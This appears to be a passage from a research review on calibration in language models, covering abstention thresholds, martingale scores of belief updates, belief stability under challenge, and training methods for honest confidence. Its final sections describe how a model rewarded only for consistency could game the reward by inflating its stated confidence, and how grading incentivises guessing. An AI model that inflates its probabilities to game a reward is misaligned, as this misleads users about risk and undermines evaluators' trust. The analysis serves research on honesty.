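In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the threshold in the prompt, so that models didn't have to calculate it. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, each increase in the threshold made the models abstain more. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. These models responded to the stakes, as Smolin and Wilder's strongest models did, but they didn't abstain enough.

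Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give no credit for abstaining, so a guess can only help. They also tried a simple check in which a model answers twice, and software replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the model judges the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

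A reward for abstaining may work better than a penalty for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for saying "I don't know", so answering scores higher on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini, which RiskEval also tested, abstained on 44% of questions about mostly obscure facts. It was right on about 65% of those it answered, compared with 47% when it answered nearly everything.

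Applying an outside threshold to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence worked slightly better than the prompt, with 68% right for the same number of answers. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the prompt worked better. Just allowing models to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

Such changes in the abstention rate don't show that a model is applying a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91%. But with that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, whereas a model applying the threshold would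 have abstained at least as often.

Without the added line, some models abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. No fixed belief can justify that pattern, which affected up to 40% of the questions for one model. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole problem. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, used the threshold when given the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

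Prompts that separate answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score may partly remedy this problem. Frontier models made better choices with such prompts, according to Moon's summary of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025).

Moon's results also show when an outside threshold is reliable. The software asked each model whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the token probabilities into a confidence. A 50% threshold on that confidence let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line and no outside rule, the models answered only 7% of the questions. They got 82% of those right but scored lower overall.

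At a threshold of 75%, the outside rule had no clear advantage. When Moon calibrated the confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the rule allowed too many wrong answers at that threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. Anyone who uses such a rule therefore needs to calibrate the confidence on questions similar to those the model will be asked.

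## Do models' probabilities and answers change as they should during reasoning and challenge?

Language models often change their probabilities in a direction predictable from the starting values. That breaks the martingale property, which requires the expected value of the next probability to equal the current one. When models reason without new evidence, they tend to move further towards the side they already favoured. When they receive new evidence, they react too strongly in some experiments and too weakly in others.

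### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure predictable changes with a regression. For each question, they take the probability *b* at the start and the change Δ*b* by the end, and fit the line

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁ × *b*.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A reasoner with the martingale property has an expected score of zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means the reverse.

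Suppose a model's probabilities for four questions start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and end at 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. Each ends a fifth farther from 50% than it started, so the score is 0.2.

Changes can be predictable even when the score is zero. If the model had raised all four probabilities by 10 points, the slope would have been zero, and the shift would have appeared only in the intercept β₀. A positive score can also have a harmless cause. If claims like these four come true 14%, 38%, 62% and 86% of the time, the model started out too cautious, and its reasoning corrected the forecasts in a predictable way.

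He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the text and assigned a probability after each step. The table shows the per-step scores for step-by-step reasoning without a special prompt. All except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero.

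| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Small scores can add up over a long chain of reasoning. If each step increases the distance between a model's probability and 50% by a tenth, a probability of 60% becomes 66% after five steps.

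He and colleagues also tried two other prompts, one telling the models to argue only for their existing belief and one telling them to consider that they might be wrong. Across all three prompt conditions, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.057 for paper review. He and colleagues report 0.086 for paper review, but that is the average of the absolute values.

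In forecasting, the prompts had the expected effect. The average score was 0.062 when models were told to argue for their existing belief, 0.018 when they were told to consider being wrong, and 0.031 with neither instruction. In paper review, however, all three negative scores came from models told to argue for their existing belief, the opposite of what was expected.

Debate also had mixed effects. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, the debate scores averaged 0.143, well above those for step-by-step reasoning. He et al. conclude from a pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment, but their paper-review scores don't support this. The sizes of the debate and step-by-step scores are hard to compare, because one turn in a debate may contain more argument than one step of reasoning.

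On forecasting questions, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, when the Martingale Score was zero, and worse than 0.25 when it was 0.04. This counts against the harmless explanation that models were correcting over-cautious starting values, since such corrections should have improved the final forecasts. It doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, because He and colleagues compared different models and prompts, and those differences could have affected both entrenchment and accuracy. They found no such link in paper review, and contested opinions have no agreed answers to check against.

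### Whose belief does the judge report?

These results depend on probabilities that GPT-4o assigned after reading another model's text. The prompt asked GPT-4o for its own probability after each step, as an independent observer, so a one-sided argument might have changed GPT-4o's probability without changing the one the reasoning model would have stated. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so later steps may have influenced the starting probability it assigned.

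Three other models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. Two people's readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, though each person read only about 20 problems. Judges can agree on which questions have high probabilities and still disagree about the small changes between steps that determine the Martingale Score.

Random errors in the readings create another problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but the judge first reads it as 70% and then as 60%. The record shows a high probability that fell. If the judge first reads 50% instead, the record shows a low probability that rose. Both errors push the slope below zero. For a rational reasoner, the slope tends towards

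−σ²/(*V* + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the errors and *V* is the variance of the true starting beliefs. If the standard deviations are 10 and 20 percentage points, the slope is −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2, although the reasoner has done nothing wrong.

If the errors at successive steps are independent, He and colleagues' positive scores therefore understate entrenchment. But a judge that overrates an argument at one step may well overrate it at the next, which would make this bias smaller. If the judge becomes increasingly persuaded while the model's belief stays the same, the score will be too high.

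Akke and colleagues correct for independent errors by using the belief from one step earlier. Their corrected slope is

Cov(*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁).

The error in *b*ₜ₋₁ doesn't affect the later change, so it no longer creates a false link between the two. In simulations of a rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the bias during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix was incomplete.

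### Too much reaction or too little?

Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best protein, chemical reaction or material. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

Even after the correction, the slopes were negative, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. By these measures, the models overreacted to new results. On average, beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as later. The pattern persisted when the prompt used generic labels instead of the chemicals' names, and when it described the problem in terms of cars, animals and trees, so specialist knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

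Beliefs inferred from the chosen experiments showed the same overreaction, which makes it less likely that the overreaction is an artifact of the judge. But choices are an imperfect guide to beliefs, because a scientist may try a new ingredient each round to learn about it, even when her beliefs haven't changed.

The two studies' findings may differ because the models in Akke et al. received results every round, while the models in He et al. received no new evidence as they reasoned. The studies also used different models and questions, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varies only the evidence.

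In the games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the experimenters know how each type of opponent behaves, so they can calculate how much an observation should change a model's belief, which the martingale property doesn't specify. Suppose one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, raising a probability of 50% to 67%. A model that changes the log odds by only half the right amount will reach 59%.

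The experimenters compared the models' belief updates, measured as changes in log odds, with the correct updates. They measured beliefs from both stated probabilities and probes of the models' activations, in repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and a game in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word. The probes' updates matched the correct ones better at first, but both kinds got worse as the games went on. For the probes, the correlation with the correct updates fell below half its initial value by round ten of the two-choice games and by the third turn of the other two. The updates also became too small. In Llama 3.1 70B, they started at about the right size and then shrank.

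One possible reason is that the models lose track of part of the history. After fifteen rounds, probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations more easily than the middle ones. The probes may also have become less reliable as the games went on, but that wouldn't explain why updates to the stated probabilities got worse as well.

### Tests that need no judge

Researchers can calculate a model's answer probabilities exactly on multiple-choice questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same question many times in one reply, so that each answer could depend on the earlier ones.

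Suppose a model assigns A a 60% probability the first time it answers a question. The second time, it assigns A 70% if its first answer was A and 45% otherwise. The average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, which matches the initial probability, so the model passes the martingale test. If the two figures were 60% and 30%, the average would fall to 48% and the model would fail. The test is lenient because it allows the probability to change after each answer. There is a case for requiring no change at all, since a model's own earlier answers provide no new evidence about the question.

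The martingale property requires a model's average probabilities to stay stable over successive answers, though stable averages don't prove that a model has the property. Llama 3.1 8B failed this test on a question from a commonsense quiz. Its average probabilities changed markedly over about the first five answers and then settled down.

Part of the drift may come from the unusual instruction to keep answering. With that instruction, Llama got 50% of the commonsense questions right, compared with 78% when it answered each one normally. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by first collecting five answers in separate, ordinary conversations and adding them to the prompt. This brought accuracy back to 78% but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to 0.20.

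They also trained the model to make its probabilities for early answers match those for later ones, which reduced the drift further. With training and the five added answers, the ECE on the commonsense questions was 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary model asked normally, and accuracy was almost the same. But the improvement wasn't consistent across tests and prompts. On a science test, the trained model had an ECE of 0.08 with five added answers and 0.19 with one, while the ordinary model had 0.13. This kind of training can also make a mistaken belief more stable.

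Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) offer a more general test in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. They draw possible observations from a model's own predictions, update the model on each one, and average the resulting forecasts. The model is coherent in their sense if that average equals its forecast before the updates. Yamin and colleagues' test with a missing fact about a patient, described in an earlier section, follows the same logic.

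Reason and colleagues measure a failure by dividing the square of the systematic shift by the variance of the updated forecasts, and call the result the *incoherence ratio*. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and expects a bulletin that is equally likely to predict rain or dry weather. It would move to 70% if the bulletin predicts rain and 40% if it predicts dry weather, so its average future forecast is 55%. The systematic shift is 5 points, and each updated forecast is 15 points from their average, so the ratio is 5²/15², or about 0.11. Someone who bets against this model over time can guarantee a gain of up to 4.8% of the model's initial wealth.

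A statistical test accompanies the ratio. Researchers start with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bet on the direction of the next simulated shift, using only the earlier shifts. If the model is coherent, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Researchers can stop as soon as it reaches 20 and conclude that the model is incoherent, but a total that stays below 20 doesn't show that the model is coherent.

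Reason and colleagues tried these tools on statistical models and small neural networks rather than language models. One of these models, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables of data. On seven of eight datasets, one of its two versions was the most accurate. But on all five classification datasets, its incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate but nearly coherent method. A model that predicts accurately may therefore still change its predictions incoherently. For a language model, researchers could generate possible news items, add each to the prompt in turn and average the new probabilities.

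### Which beliefs survive a challenge?

Two beliefs with the same probability can differ in how well they withstand pressure. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, adapt Leitgeb's idea that a belief should stay probable given anything one doesn't reject. For a believed claim *P* and a threshold *t*, they define

stability of *P* = share of the other claims *x* the model does not reject for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

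If there are ten such claims and *P* stays above the threshold given eight of them, its stability is 0.8. A model may give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

Dies and colleagues estimate these probabilities from activations in three steps:

1. They train a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples contain invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. The model counts as believing a claim if "true" gets the highest probability, and as suspending judgment if "neither" does.
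2. They set *t* to the lowest probability of "true" among the claims the model believes. With three classes, *t* can be below one half, so this is a weaker requirement than Leitgeb's.
3. They give the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and use a second probe to estimate how likely each is to be true.

The third step is the weakest. The second probe's training labels depend only on whether *x* and *P* are true, false or neither, not on whether *x* is evidence for *P*. Most pairs in the tests are also unrelated, such as claims about two different cities, so learning one should not change the probability of the other. A low score may therefore show that extra text disturbs the probe's reading, rather than that the belief conflicts with something else the model accepts. An alternative way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked claims similarly but gave much higher scores,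 so the meaning of a stability of 0.8 depends on the estimation method.

The stability measure still contains information that probability alone doesn't. Across 12 open models, a claim's probability typically explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability. After Dies and colleagues removed the variation explained by probability, the same claims still tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, although correlations between models were typically only 0.23 to 0.31.

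To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers compared pairs of beliefs that had similar probabilities but differed in stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." They measured how much the probability of the original answer changed on average, in either direction. It changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

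The differences were small, typically between 1 and 3 percentage points per challenge. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The combinations share many of the same claims, so they are not independent tests.

The measure doesn't record whether the answer changed. If the probability of the original answer goes from 90% to 80%, back to 90% and then to 80% again, the average movement is 10 points and the answer stays the same. If it falls from 55% to 45% and stays there, the average movement is only 3.3 points, but the answer changes. Pal and colleagues' challenge experiment did record whether models kept their answers, so combining the two methods would show whether unstable beliefs lead to more reversals.

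Resistance to a challenge isn't always good. An objection like "I'm not convinced" gives a model little reason to abandon a correct answer, but a model that keeps a false belief through every objection is also highly stable.

### Forecasts over days and weeks

All these experiments follow a model through a single piece of reasoning, a game or a conversation. There is less evidence about how models revise their forecasts on the same question as news arrives. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters. Giving models all the news between two dates, instead of only the latest item, brought no consistent improvement. For Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, it often made the revisions agree less in direction with the human ones. Human revisions are an imperfect standard, though, since Augenblick and Rabin found that people's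 forecasts moved too much.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares the accuracy of models' forecasts at different times before an event. The forecasts generally became more accurate as the event approached. Some models were more accurate than betting markets early on, but the markets responded faster to late news and overtook them. Average accuracy at each stage doesn't show whether an observer could have predicted the revisions to a model's forecasts, or whether its yes-or-no answer changed when its probability crossed the threshold.

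Researchers could test this by asking a model for a probability and a yes-or-no answer to each question every day until the question is settled. They could then check the probabilities against Augenblick and Rabin's limit on movement, or apply the test in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026), which uses only the revisions in a series of forecasts.

They would have to separate changes of mind from random variation, which had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in Yamin and colleagues' diagnostic tasks. Over 30 daily changes, independent variation of that size would add 0.60 to the expected sum of squared changes, more than twice the maximum that real changes of mind should add on average. If the model's underlying estimate stayed at 55% and it answered "yes" whenever that day's stated probability was above 50%, its answer would change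 on about 43% of days even with no news. Averaging 25 separate replies each day would reduce the amount added by random variation from 0.60 to 0.024.

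## Can training bring probabilities and answers into line?

Training can make a model's stated probabilities much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on questions like those it trained on. Teaching a model to answer or abstain at whatever threshold the user sets has proved harder. Training that rewards consistency alone can also produce probabilities that agree with one another but have nothing to do with the truth.

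### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. Under this scoring, someone who doesn't know a person's birthday should still name a date, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

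Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading. Developers choose training data, methods and models partly by test scores, so the grading can shape how models behave. The group's 2026 study shows how this might happen. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, replacing GPT-5's inconsistent answers with "I don't know" lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same change would have raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

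This account explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't take the stated probability into account, so a model could guess and give its answer only a 10% chance of being correct without lowering its score.

### Putting the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the threshold formula from the second section, and a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points.

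A model has what Kalai and colleagues call *behavioral calibration* if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds a given confidence target. An auditor can check this without asking for a probability, by comparing accuracy and errors at different targets. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions at a target of 75%, and 40 of those 60 at a target of 90%. Its chance of being right on each of the 20 questions it dropped should be between 75% and 90%, so apart from chance variation, it should get 15 to 18 of them right. At a target of 0% it must answer every question, including the 40 it declined at 75%, and it should get no more than 30 of those right, again apart from chance variation.

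Users rarely state a target, so even a model that follows targets perfectly in tests would have to estimate how bad an error would be for a particular user.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the stated probability directly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, its reward is

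*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's expected score is highest, at *p*², when its stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that its answer is right. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also choose its most probable answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%. An answer with a 30% chance has an expected score of at most 0.09.

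Without the reward for being right, the best strategy would be to give an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which has no squared error. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score brings this problem back. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right then earns less than a deliberately wrong one given with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in training.

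| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

After training on right answers only, the model nearly always claimed 90% to 100% confidence, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The combined reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The model trained only on squared error learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, as expected from the mathematics.

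The model trained with the combined reward was also told to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward mattered more than the analysis. Without the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other tests, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

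### Training models to follow a target

A model can state a calibrated probability and still give a yes-or-no answer that doesn't match it. Separate software can apply a threshold to the probability to decide the answer. Researchers have also tried training models to make the decision themselves, by rewarding them for answering or abstaining correctly at different targets.

In theory, this rewards the same thing as Damani and colleagues' method. Suppose the target *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*. If a model answers whenever the target is below *q*, its average score is

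- *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 if its answer is right, and
- (1 − *q*²)/2 if its answer is wrong.

Both equal half the sum of 1 and Damani and colleagues' reward for stating *q*, so the best cut-off is the true probability. In practice, though, the model must now read the target and compare it with its own confidence, which models often do badly. Kumaran and colleagues chose a prompt that made Gemma 3 respond to targets, but found that it still gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight as it gave the target.

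A model learns much less from a single fixed target. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, so it could learn only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31. They add that a model which learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

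The explicit risk thresholding method varies the confidence target. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method's prompt gives the model a maths problem, the target and the matching penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the researchers who proposed the method reported that models did not learn to behave differently at different targets. The 2026 paper presents another method, RLEC, which is meant to teach models to adjust their decisions to the target without an outside rule.

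### Teaching confidence from repeated samples

A model can also be trained to state confidence levels derived from its own repeated answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). Probes of its activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.84, so the activations contained information about correctness that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

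Cacioli drew ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence for each question by how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this count self-consistency, but it depends on whether the answers are correct as well as whether they agree. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would have a target of 5%. The method therefore needs questions with known answers.

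Under the plan, the training set included only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. The model could fit nearly all of them by always giving 95%, and it learned to do that. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the registered rules.

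Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, the AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each question with its own target, not just on practising the format.

But the repaired model almost always said either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. It may have favored these extremes because it had got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of the training questions, so it saw few examples of moderate confidence. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. Training on wrong answers can't be the whole reason, since accuracy fell just as much when the plan excluded them. Because the answers changed along with the confidence, some of the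 increase in AUROC may come from answers that were easier to judge. The result also comes from one training run of one small model.

### Penalties that need no correct answers

All these methods require knowing which answers are right. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that can be calculated from a model's replies alone. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed Dutch-book profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

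Andrews proposes a similar penalty for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model buys more rain tickets than dry-day tickets when both cost 50 cents, but more dry-day tickets when rain tickets cost 40 cents and dry-day tickets cost 60. The first purchase suggests that the model considers rain at least as likely as dry weather, and the second suggests that it considers rain less likely. No single belief explains both purchases if the model is risk-averse or risk-neutral and values money the same in either weather.

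These penalties wouldn't apply to Ana, who gives rain a 70% chance but says it won't rain. If she also bet as though the chance were 30%, her stated probabilities would still be coherent and her bets would fit a single belief. The penalty for choices doesn't depend on whether that belief matches the probability she stated.

Andrews reports no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models with a simple Dutch-book penalty. The penalty covered bets on a claim and its negation, and on the same claim in two question formats. Before training, the typical guaranteed profit on negations for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.24. Training on known facts alone raised it to 0.33, while training on the same facts with the penalty cut it to 0.003. But two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model might give every claim a probability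 of 50%, or give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer tracked the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a squared-error penalty on claims known to be true or false. In ten new runs, the typical profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained only on facts, and accuracy on new facts was about the same (85% and 83%). One run clearly deteriorated. The squared-error penalty alone didn't make probabilities agree across question formats, so the Dutch-book penalty also contributed. With the same settings, one of four runs of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

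Rewarding accuracy can improve coherence too. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced its incoherence, although the training didn't target coherence.

### Making the probability fit the answer

Like a reward for coherence, a reward for matching decisions to probabilities doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and should answer only if that chance is at least 75%. It can be consistent by stating 60% and abstaining, or by stating 80% and answering. A reward for consistency alone would be the same in both cases, though the second misleads the user about the risk.

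Rewards based on the truth can distinguish a model that states 60% and abstains from one that states 80% and answers. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Stating 80% instead of 60% also raises the expected squared error by 0.04. A model that did as well as possible on both measures would state 60% and abstain, so it would be consistent without any extra reward for consistency.

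Training may not achieve this in practice. Most of the models in RiskEval almost never abstained, and if that is hard to change, inflating the stated probability may be the easier way to become consistent. In this example, a model that always answers would score higher by giving 80% if the consistency bonus were more than 0.04. The squared-error penalty must therefore outweigh the bonus. It should also apply to questions on which the model abstains, because otherwise the model could give any low probability that is consistent with abstaining, even if it is inaccurate.

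The risk is greatest for questions without known answers, where consistency may be the only thing a developer can reward. Mixing in questions with known answers, as Dragonevskiy did, partly ties the probabilities to the truth, but doesn't guarantee that the model will give honest probabilities on other questions. A developer can check the model's honesty, as Yamin and colleagues do, by comparing the probability with one the model gave in a separate conversation before it had seen the stakes.
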